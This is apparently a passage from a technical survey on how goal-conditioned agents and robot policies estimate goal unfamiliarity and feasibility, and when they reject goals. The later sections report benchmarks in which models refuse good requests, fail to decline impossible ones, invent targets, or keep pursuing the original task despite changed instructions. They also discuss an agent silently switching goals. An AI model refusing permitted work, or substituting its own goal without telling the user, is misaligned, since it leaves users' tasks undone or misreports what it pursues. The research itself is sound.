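A designer can score how unfamiliar a goal is before the agent moves and use the score as a warning of possible failure, whereas diagnosing a failure requires running the agent until it fails. Agents sometimes reach unfamiliar goals and fail at familiar ones, so the designer also has to check whether a high score predicts failure.

### Lack of data and chance

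Only epistemic uncertainty indicates an unfamiliar goal. It comes from a lack of data and shrinks as relevant data arrives, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much data the agent has. After 10,000 attempts to use a teleporter that works one time in three, an agent can know the odds almost exactly but still can't predict whether the next attempt will work, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Before its first attempt with a new teleporter, it also has epistemic uncertainty, because it doesn't know the odds.

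*SEVI* (2026) trained a safety model for a robot that plugs in a USB connector, using 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recorded trajectories. The model's epistemic uncertainty on 50 other trajectories fell as the training data grew. The system uses predicted risk as a separate signal, because an action can be dangerous even if the data covers it well.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) points out that what counts as chance also depends on the model's inputs. If the input doesn't distinguish a slippery floor from a normal one, the model treats the difference as chance, however much data it gets.

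### High values and decisive policies

A high value predicts success but doesn't measure how much training data supports that prediction. Even an unreachable goal can get a high value, as the discussion of overrating showed.

How strongly a policy favors one action is not a reliable sign of how familiar a goal is. Suppose a policy scores the actions "left" and "right", and the score for "right" is higher by 0.2 for each centimeter to the goal. At 10 cm, the edge of the training data, the policy chooses "right" with probability 88%. At 30 cm, where it has no data, the probability is 99.8%. Conversely, a policy may split its probability evenly between two equally good routes to a familiar goal.

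In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty scores on ten simulated household tasks. They measured the rank correlation between each task's average score and its failure rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the spread of a single policy's actions, −0.09 for its language model's next-word uncertainty, and 0.75 for disagreement between two separately trained policies.

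### Disagreement among value functions

An ensemble consists of K value functions that start from different random weights and often train on different samples. Its disagreement about a goal is the standard deviation of their estimates:

d(s, a, g) = √( (1/K) Σₖ ( Qₖ(s, a, g) − Q̄(s, a, g) )² ),

where Q̄ is their average. If five networks give one goal the values 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, the disagreement is 0.014. If they give another goal 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is still 0.60, but the disagreement is 0.28.

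*DISCOVER* (2025) uses disagreement among six value networks to choose training goals. The networks converge to the same value for examples they have trained on often enough and differ more on rare ones. GOAT uses disagreement among five networks to reweight its training data.

However, disagreement also depends on how hard a goal is, so it is not a plain measure of novelty. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) found that disagreement was highest for goals at the edge of what the agent could reach. Every network gave low values to goals that were far too hard, so disagreement about them was low. A system that accepted every goal with low disagreement would accept these too, unless it also checked the value.

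Networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble to predict a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a center. At distances outside the training range, the average error was 2.42, but the disagreement between networks was only 9% of that. All the networks extended the curve as a straight line in the same direction.

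### Distance and density in latent space

A simpler score is the distance from the latent goal to the nearest latent goal in the training data. Density methods also take account of how the training data spreads. One common method fits several Gaussian distributions to the training vectors and uses the Mahalanobis distance to the closest one:

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

where μ is the distribution's mean and Σ its covariance. If the data has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a point 5 units from the mean scores 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

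Keller and colleagues instead use the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) ( K + λI )⁻¹ k(Z, z).

Here Z is the set of training vectors, k is a kernel that measures similarity and falls from 1 toward 0 with distance, K is the matrix of similarities among the training vectors, and λ is a small constant. With a single training vector and λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 at that vector, 0.22 at a distance of half the kernel's width, 0.63 at one width and almost 1 at three widths. The method needs only one policy and does not change it.

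One version of this score reached a correlation of 0.77 with task failure, about the same as the two-policy ensemble, and took 0.8 minutes of computing instead of 38.8 to score 500 starting situations. But counting the demonstrations of each task gave 0.82, so the test mainly measures whether a score recognizes which tasks the training covered. Within a task, the best score gave a failure a higher uncertainty than a success only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

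### Universal value-function uncertainties

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, estimate ensemble disagreement without training an ensemble. Their method, UVU, uses a fixed network f(s, a, g) with random weights and a second network q(s, a, g) that learns. For each recorded step from s to s′, the fixed network defines an artificial reward:

r = f(s, a, g) − γ f(s′, a′, g),

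where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. The learner trains by temporal-difference learning toward r + γ q(s′, a′, g), and the uncertainty score is

( q(s, a, g) − f(s, a, g) )².

The fixed network f is a correct value function for this reward, because replacing q with f in the target gives f(s, a, g). If the data covers every action the policy would take, the learner can recover f and the error disappears. If any of those actions is missing, other functions fit the recorded steps equally well.

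Subtracting f from both sides of the learner's equation shows how a gap in the data affects earlier states:

q(s, a, g) − f(s, a, g) = γ [ q(s′, a′, g) − f(s′, a′, g) ].

If the difference is 1 at the missing action and γ is 0.7, it is 0.7 one step earlier, 0.49 two steps earlier and 0.34 three steps earlier. The score at the start can therefore indicate missing data later on the route. An older method, random network distillation, trains the learner to copy the fixed network directly. Its error indicates only whether the current input is new, so a familiar start with a familiar goal scores low even if the policy soon goes outside the training data.

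Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, half of UVU's squared error equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble of value functions with the same architecture. The factor of one half comes from both networks starting with random weights. A version of UVU with M outputs gives an estimate with the same distribution as the variance of M + 1 separate value functions. The proof assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed policy and infinitely small training steps. The equivalence means that UVU has the same weaknesses as an ensemble, including a low uncertainty estimate when the ensemble's members would agree on a wrong answer.

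The experiments used a grid room with four doors of different colors. Each of the six tasks was to open a door of a particular color, and the agent earned a reward of 1 each time it did so. The policy that collected the data was competent only when that door was on the south or west wall. At the start of each run, the agent had to decline four of the six tasks and then received one of the other two. An agent that chose perfectly would decline the two tasks whose colors were absent from the room and the two whose doors were on the walls that the data covered badly, leaving the two tasks that the data supported.

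The table gives the average return in the smallest and largest rooms.

| How the agent chose tasks to decline | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with an added novelty term | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

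UVU matched the ensemble of 35 with much less computation. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap in both rooms, so the small differences between them mean little. All six colors occurred as tasks in training, so the test shows that the score can identify familiar goals with poor data, but not whether it can identify a color absent from training. The number of refusals was also fixed, so the agent never had to decide how much uncertainty should lead it to refuse a task.

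### When the encoder hides the difference

If the encoder gives an unseen goal the same vector as a trained one, any score computed from the state and that vector is the same for both goals in any given state. This applies to nearest-neighbor distance, density, UVU and any ensemble whose members share the encoder, however many members it has.

Partial compression can even reverse the ranking. This happens with the encoder ψ(g) = tanh(g/5) from the discussion of contrastive training when the training goals are the whole numbers from 0 to 10.

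| Requested goal | Distance to the nearest training goal | The same distance in latent space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.098 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.035 |

The latent score rates goal 20 as more familiar than goal 0.5, which lies between two training goals.

Information can also be lost after the encoder. Khan and Šiljak trained three networks on top of a frozen image encoder to predict how a robot's pushes move a T-shaped block. On a slippery floor, prediction error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm went off in 5% of unchanged runs, but in only 2% of slippery ones and 3% of runs after a hard shove to the block.

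The encoder had preserved the block's position to within 2.7 pixels, but the predictors did not use its motion. Removing all motion from their input frames hardly changed their error. Comparing each prediction with the next real image revealed the slippery floor, but only after the robot had moved. The study tested changed physics in one task, not changed goals, and its three networks had relatively little training.

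A score computed from the raw goal avoids the encoder's errors. In the door experiments, UVU received the color code directly. Keller and colleagues compared scores computed from a robot's instruction before and after the policy's network combines it with the other inputs. The table gives the probability that a reworded instruction gets a higher score than an original one.

| Score | Strong paraphrase | Synonyms for all object words |
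|---|---|---|
| Instruction before mixing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction after mixing | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The score computed from the instruction before mixing did best, but this did not test aliasing because the encoder evidently preserved these changes. That score averages the word vectors, so it would be the same for "put the red cube on the blue cube" and "put the blue cube on the red cube". Scoring each input separately also misses new combinations of familiar inputs, which scores computed after mixing can detect. Refusing a paraphrase because its wording is unfamiliar would be a mistake if the policy can follow it, since the task is the same.

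Using both kinds of score can help locate aliasing. If a goal is far from the training data in raw form but close to it in latent space, the encoder may have merged it with a familiar goal. The designer can then check whether the two goals need different actions.

### Setting a threshold

*UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, so a cutoff chosen for one task may not suit another. Conformal calibration sets the cutoff from data. The designer collects n goals that the agent should accept, computes their scores, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the score at position

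⌈ (n + 1)(1 − α) ⌉,

where α is the allowed rate of false refusals and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration goals and α = 0.05, this is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The agent refuses any goal that scores higher than the 190th smallest score.

If a new goal comes from the same source as the 199 calibration goals, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 200 scores. It exceeds the cutoff only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This rate is an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a rate of 6.5% for a particular set would not be surprising.

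The calibration goals must not come from the training set. If the score is a distance to the nearest training goal, for example, a training goal would score zero, which would make the cutoff too low and cause the agent to refuse too many new goals. The calibration scores should also match how the agent uses the cutoff. An agent that checks its score at each of 50 steps has many more chances to raise a false alarm than one that checks once. The designer can correct for this by calibrating on the highest score in each run.

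The 5% limit applies only to goals like those in the calibration set and does not guarantee that the agent will catch unfamiliar ones. If the encoder makes unfamiliar goals look like calibration goals, the agent will refuse only about 5% of them too. Calibration data can also have the same gaps as training data. In the grid world from *Dueling World Models*, where every recording stopped at the goal, a calibration set drawn from the starting states would also have lacked the goal state. The designer can measure the detection rate only by deliberately withholding some goals and scoring them.

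### Robots that act, think or abstain

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes a system that decides before each run whether a robot should attempt a task. It joins image and text features from the policy's frozen network and computes their Mahalanobis distance to the closest of three Gaussian distributions. A small network converts this score into one of three decisions, "act", "think" or "abstain", and the policy runs only if the decision is "act". If it is "think", the system has the model describe the scene, adds the description to the instruction and scores the request again. The robot abstains if the second result isn't "act".

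On a balanced measure of accuracy over the three decisions, the combined features scored 86%, images alone 84% and text alone 55%. A nearest-neighbor score on the images reached 74%. The system did worse when it combined all the scores, reaching only 71%.

With one policy, SmolVLA, the system ran 720 simulated episodes with familiar and altered tasks. It abstained in 411, and the policy would have failed in 390 of them. When it let the robot act, the robot succeeded in 291 of 309 episodes (94%), compared with 37% when the policy attempted every episode. Many of these decisions were easy, because on a third of the episodes the policy alone almost never succeeded.

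A real robot arm abstained in 25 of 30 runs with unfamiliar objects or ambiguous instructions, and 23 of those abstentions prevented failures. Across all 90 runs, it abstained 40 times, and 34 of those abstentions prevented failures.

The decision network learned from runs labeled as successes or failures, so these results don't show how well unfamiliarity predicts failure without those labels. The system also decides only once, at the start, so it can't respond if someone moves an object during the run.

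*Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score to choose a drone's path to a goal image. The model predicts what the drone's camera would show at the end of each path and how that view could plausibly vary. The score counts only the differences from the goal image that this variation can't explain. The drone reached 76 of 100 goals, compared with 70 for the same model without the variation. That difference could be due to chance, but the method also chose better paths in larger offline tests. The score measures how well a path fits the goal rather than how familiar the goal is, and the drone never refuses a goal.

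When goals are images, such scores also depend on the encoder. In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025), the encoder sometimes gave a wrong estimate of how close a robot was to its goal when different places looked alike.

### The objection to added estimators

Rocha and colleagues argue that adding an uncertainty score to a trained network can't work in general. Whether the data is enough to determine an answer depends on the rule that produced the data, and a score from a network that hasn't learned that rule can't show whether the data is enough.

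In one experiment, networks were trained to predict sin(x² + y²) from 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, then tested at distances up to 4. The function repeats each time x² + y² grows by 2π. A program that searched for a formula recovered the rule, and given that rule, the training data determines the answers for 56.3% of the distant points. Those points were farther from the training data than the rest (1.16 compared with 0.82 on average), and an ensemble of six networks disagreed more about them (0.78 compared with 0.57). By both measures, the answerable points therefore appeared more uncertain than the others.

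However, refusing all the distant points would have been correct for the ensemble itself. Its average error was 4.43 on the answerable points and 4.21 on the others, although the function stays between −1 and 1. Only the program that had found the formula could answer the answerable points. The experiment shows that an added score can't identify which points a better model could answer, but it doesn't rule out using the score to predict the current model's failures. Using scores this way clearly improved the results in the door and robot experiments.

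The objection is stronger when the policy generalizes beyond its training data. In the semicircle task, for example, GOAT with enough data reached most goals at twice the radius of its training trajectories. A distance cutoff calibrated on the training range would rule out most of those goals, even though the agent can reach them.

A designer can test whether unfamiliarity scores predict failure by letting the agent attempt goals withheld from training, whatever their scores, then comparing the scores of its successes and failures. If the scores are about the same, refusing the highest-scoring goals prevents some successes without making the remaining attempts more reliable.

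## Rejecting goals that cannot be reached

A familiarity score compares a goal with the training data, but whether the agent can reach the goal depends on where the agent is now. It may be unable to reach a familiar state, as in the sword game, or able to reach an unfamiliar one, as in the 60 cm push. The agent therefore needs a separate estimate of feasibility, and training that estimate requires examples that ordinary hindsight relabeling leaves out.

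### Three kinds of target

Zhao and colleagues study agents that propose their own targets while planning. A generator, a model trained on past experience, produces candidate states, and the agent chooses one to pursue next. The agent can't reach some of these states.

In their full game, the agent moves on a grid with patches of lava and has to collect a sword and a shield before reaching a monster. Touching lava or reaching the monster without both items ends the episode. Each pickup is permanent and makes some states unreachable. Suppose the agent holds only the sword.

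| Kind of target | Example | Can the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable state | Standing next to the shield, sword in hand | Yes |
| Not a state of the game | A picture of the grid with no agent in it | No, and no other agent could |
| Real state, closed off from here | Holding only the shield | No, but an agent with neither item could |

A target can also stand for a set of states, such as a cell and its neighbors. The paper proves that unreachable states in the set don't affect the target's feasibility, so the target is infeasible only if the agent can reach none of the states in the set.

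Targets the agent cannot reach distort planning because the planner scores a target as the expected reward on the way there plus the discounted value of the target state. If the agent never arrives, the score includes reward it will never collect. A target image with no agent in it has no correct value, so its score depends on whatever the value network outputs.

### Why achieved targets are not enough

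Relabeling with future states alone gives an evaluator no examples of failure. Adding earlier states from the same episode supplies some targets that the agent can no longer reach, but not all of them. For example, an agent that picks up the sword first and the shield second never holds only the shield. That state occurs only in episodes where the agent took the shield first, so the evaluator needs targets from other episodes to learn that an agent holding the sword cannot reach it.

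Episodes never contain states that don't belong to the game. Only the generator can supply them, so Zhao and colleagues also relabel some training examples with the generator's proposals. They relabel these examples when training on them, because the proposals change as the generator learns.

The mixture of 50% same-episode, 25% other-episode and 25% generated targets comes from two steps. The algorithm first draws two thirds of the targets from the same episode and one third from other episodes. It then replaces a random quarter of all the targets with generated ones, which leaves 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 from the same episode and 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 from other episodes.

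By contrast, the generator proposed closed-off targets much less often when it trained only on future states than when it trained on states from the whole episode or from other episodes.

### Predicting the time to reach a target

The evaluator learns D(s, g), the number of steps the agent's policy takes to get from state s to target g. For each recorded step from s to s′, it applies the update

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

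where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without reaching it.

For a reachable target, the estimates converge to the true distances because the distance at the target itself is fixed at 0. With an infeasible target, no state has a distance of 0, so the estimates grow without limit. If the network's initial estimate is 3 steps from every state, one round of updates raises it to 4, the next to 5, and so on.

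The evaluator predicts a probability for each possible number of steps, not just an average. In the experiments it has 16 outputs. The first 15 give the probabilities of arriving in exactly 1 to 15 steps, and the last covers everything later, including never. Suppose the outputs are 0.1 for 3 steps, 0.6 for 4, 0.2 for 5 and 0.1 for the last. The probability of arriving is then 0.7 within 4 steps and 0.9 within 15. One evaluator can therefore work with planners that look one step ahead or many.

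This design can't distinguish a target 20 steps away from one that the agent can never reach, because it assigns the probability for both to the last output. The estimate also depends on the agent's current policy, so a less capable agent may reject a target that a better one could reach. Like a familiarity score, an evaluator that receives only the latent goal also can't distinguish goals that the encoder maps to the same latent representation.

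### Eight experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested three planning agents, and the evaluator alone, in two games each. The second game gives the agent both items at the start. It has no closed-off states of this kind, so its infeasible targets are mainly pictures that match no state. Both games are small enough to compute the true distances exactly.

| Agent | How it uses targets | Effect of the evaluator in both games |
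|---|---|---|
| Skipper | Plans a route through a graph of candidate states | Chose fewer infeasible targets and did better on new tasks |
| LEAP | Searches for a single chain of subgoals | Planned fewer infeasible subgoals and did better on new tasks |
| Dyna | Trains its values on simulated next states | Learned more accurate values and did better on training tasks |
| None (random movement) | Targets that each cover a cell and its neighbors | Estimated times moved toward the true ones |

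In the first four experiments, the agents trained on 50 layouts and then faced 80 new ones, some with a lower lava density than in training and some with a higher one. Each result combines 20 training runs. The Dyna experiments measured performance only on the training layouts, so they don't show how the agents perform on new tasks.

The standard mixture was not always the best. Skipper did best in the sword-and-shield game when half of its targets came from other episodes, and in the second game when half were generated. LEAP did best with generated targets even in the sword-and-shield game. The researchers suggest that the generated targets also improved LEAP's estimates for reachable targets.

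All eight experiments use small grids that the agent can see in full. Zhao and colleagues also attached the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that can handle continuous movement and partial views, but they lacked the computing power to produce results.

### From rejected proposals to chosen plans

In the Skipper experiment with the sword and shield, about 3% of the generator's proposals matched no state of the game and about 5% were closed off, or 8% in all. Suppose an evaluator rejects 90% of infeasible proposals and 5% of feasible ones. These two rates are assumptions, not measurements. Out of 1,000 proposals:

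| | Proposed | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Feasible | 920 | 46 | 874 |
| Total | 1,000 | 118 | 882 |

Infeasible targets make up 8 of the 882 accepted proposals, or 0.9%. But 46 of the 118 rejections, or 39%, are mistakes.

The 0.9% is the chance that an accepted proposal picked at random is infeasible, but planners pick the proposal that looks best. If a planner compares 20 accepted proposals, the chance that at least one is infeasible is 1 − 0.991²⁰, or about 17%. If an infeasible proposal always looks better than the feasible ones, the planner chooses an infeasible target in about 17% of its decisions. Without the evaluator, it would do so in 81%.

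Infeasible targets can look better than feasible ones because taking a maximum favors overestimates, and the agent's experience never corrects the value of a state it doesn't reach. The infeasible targets that the evaluator fails to reject may also be the most convincing.

One bad subgoal also spoils LEAP's whole chain. With three subgoals per chain and independent errors, an 8% rate of infeasible proposals would spoil 22% of chains, and a 0.9% rate would spoil 2.7%. LEAP searches for the best-scoring chain by refining a population of 512 candidates over ten rounds, so it can choose a chain that scores well only because its estimates are wrong. In the original 12-by-12 sword-and-shield game, LEAP failed so often that the researchers switched to an 8-by-8 grid. Skipper can recover more easily because its graph contains alternative targets.

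### A theorem about unreachable goals

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use feasibility to choose goals for exploration. Their score for a goal g from state s is

score(g | s) = V(s, g) / n(g), with V(s, g) = E[ γᵀ ],

where n(g) counts the visits to g, T is the number of steps until the agent reaches it, and γᵀ counts as 0 if the agent never does. The score favors goals that are rarely visited but quick to reach.

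If no available policy has any chance of reaching g, its score is provably 0, however rare the goal is. T is then infinite on every run, so every term in the average is 0. A goal with even a small chance of success has a positive score. The agent's current state has V = 1 and therefore a positive score, so an unreachable goal can never have the highest score if the current state is among the candidates.

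The theorem applies to the true V, but an agent has only a learned estimate. Suppose the agent starts each episode in one of two unconnected rooms and is now in the first. A tile in the other room has 2 visits, and a tile 50 steps away in this room has 10. With γ = 0.99, the reachable tile scores 0.605 / 10 = 0.061. The tile in the other room should score 0, but if the network estimates its value at 0.13, it scores 0.13 / 2 = 0.065 and the agent chooses it. Dividing by a small count magnifies the error, and the network has also had the least training on rarely visited goals.

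In two grid worlds where the researchers knew exactly which goals were reachable, an agent using the learned score chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as one using novelty alone. Most of the remaining mistakes came early in training. AdaGoal, which chooses goals by disagreement among value networks, kept selecting unreachable goals throughout. The candidate goals came from states the agent had already visited, so the test covered closed-off states but not impossible ones.

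### What to do after a rejection

The simplest response to a rejected goal is to propose another. Zhao and colleagues let the agent generate a new goal or explore at random. Dyna doesn't need a replacement, so it skips the training update if the evaluator estimates less than a 5% chance that the simulated next state is one step away.

A goal can also become unreachable after the agent has accepted it. The agent in *SUN* drops its goal if the estimated value falls below what it was when the agent chose the goal. In a deterministic world with exact values, the value rises with every step toward the goal, so a fall means either that the estimate was wrong or that chance has moved the agent somewhere worse. Averaged over training, the agent covered 86.0% of the goal space with this rule, compared with 83.5% when it reconsidered its goal at every step and 82.5% when it usually kept one goal for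 the whole episode.

These responses suit subgoals that the agent chose for itself. If a user asks for the blue cube in the square tray and the agent rejects that goal, it should stop and explain, or ask what the user wants. If it switched to a different goal without telling the user, it would be competently pursuing something the user didn't ask for. Mistaken rejections also do more harm here, because rejecting a good request leaves the user's task undone, while an agent that rejects a good subgoal only has to propose another. If the goal may just be too far away for the evaluator to judge, the agent can look for a nearer subgoal on the way before it refuses.

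When an agent lacks information, it makes sense to explore before rejecting a goal, as long as exploring does no irreversible damage. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that look for an object in a named room of a scanned building. In half of the instructions, the object is not in that room, and the correct answer is "not found". An agent can't tell from a single view that the object is missing.

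Agents that learned by imitation to reject unreachable goals often gave up too early, because recorded searches do not clearly show when a search is complete. The main score therefore requires the right room and the right answer, and also depends on how much of the room the agent saw and how long it searched. The researchers' method, which uses a trained navigator to find the room and language and vision models to search it, scored 6.1 out of 100. The imitation agent scored 4.2, and two agents based on language models scored 1.0 and 1.5.

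### Robots given impossible requests

Robot planners that can refuse in words seldom do so unprompted. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or question. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or questioned 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner built for robotics, 16.5%. On average, the models declined 41.3% of requests for an object that was not in the picture, but only 2.6% of requests that could refer to several objects. GPT-5.4 declined less often with more reasoning effort.

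When GPT-5.4 failed to decline, it most often picked one of several possible targets without asking. In 430 cases it invented a target that was not in the picture. Only 50 of the instructions were physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, so the overall figures are weak evidence of how the model handles that kind of request.

On a subset of 1,000 instructions, prompts that told the models they could decline and included examples raised the robotics planner's score from 18.2% to 93.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.6%. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for a refusal or a question, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore can't measure how many good requests the models would refuse with the new prompts.

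Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight robot policies that turn instructions directly into movement. They left each simulated scene as it was but changed the instruction so that no robot could carry it out. They compared each run with one where the same policy received the original, valid instruction. When the new instruction was physically impossible, the policies still completed the original task in 16.5% to 68.0% of trials, depending on the policy.

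A policy that failed at the original task could still be attempting it. Hou and colleagues examined cases of all kinds in which a policy succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the changed one. On average, the robot's hand still moved 59% to 74% as far toward the original object as it had in the valid run, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. A count of failures would not separate these runs from any real refusals.

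A prompt that told the policies to check the request first did not reliably help. With this prompt, OpenVLA completed the original task 5.4 points less often under changed instructions, but 20.2 points less often under valid ones. For π₀-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The prompt mostly disrupted these two policies instead of making them selective about which instructions to follow.

Another approach is to train the robot to refuse infeasible commands. In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that can do this and still carry out feasible commands. Their benchmark of over 14,000 samples includes both new instructions that the robot can carry out and defective ones, so it can measure wrongful refusals and failures to refuse.
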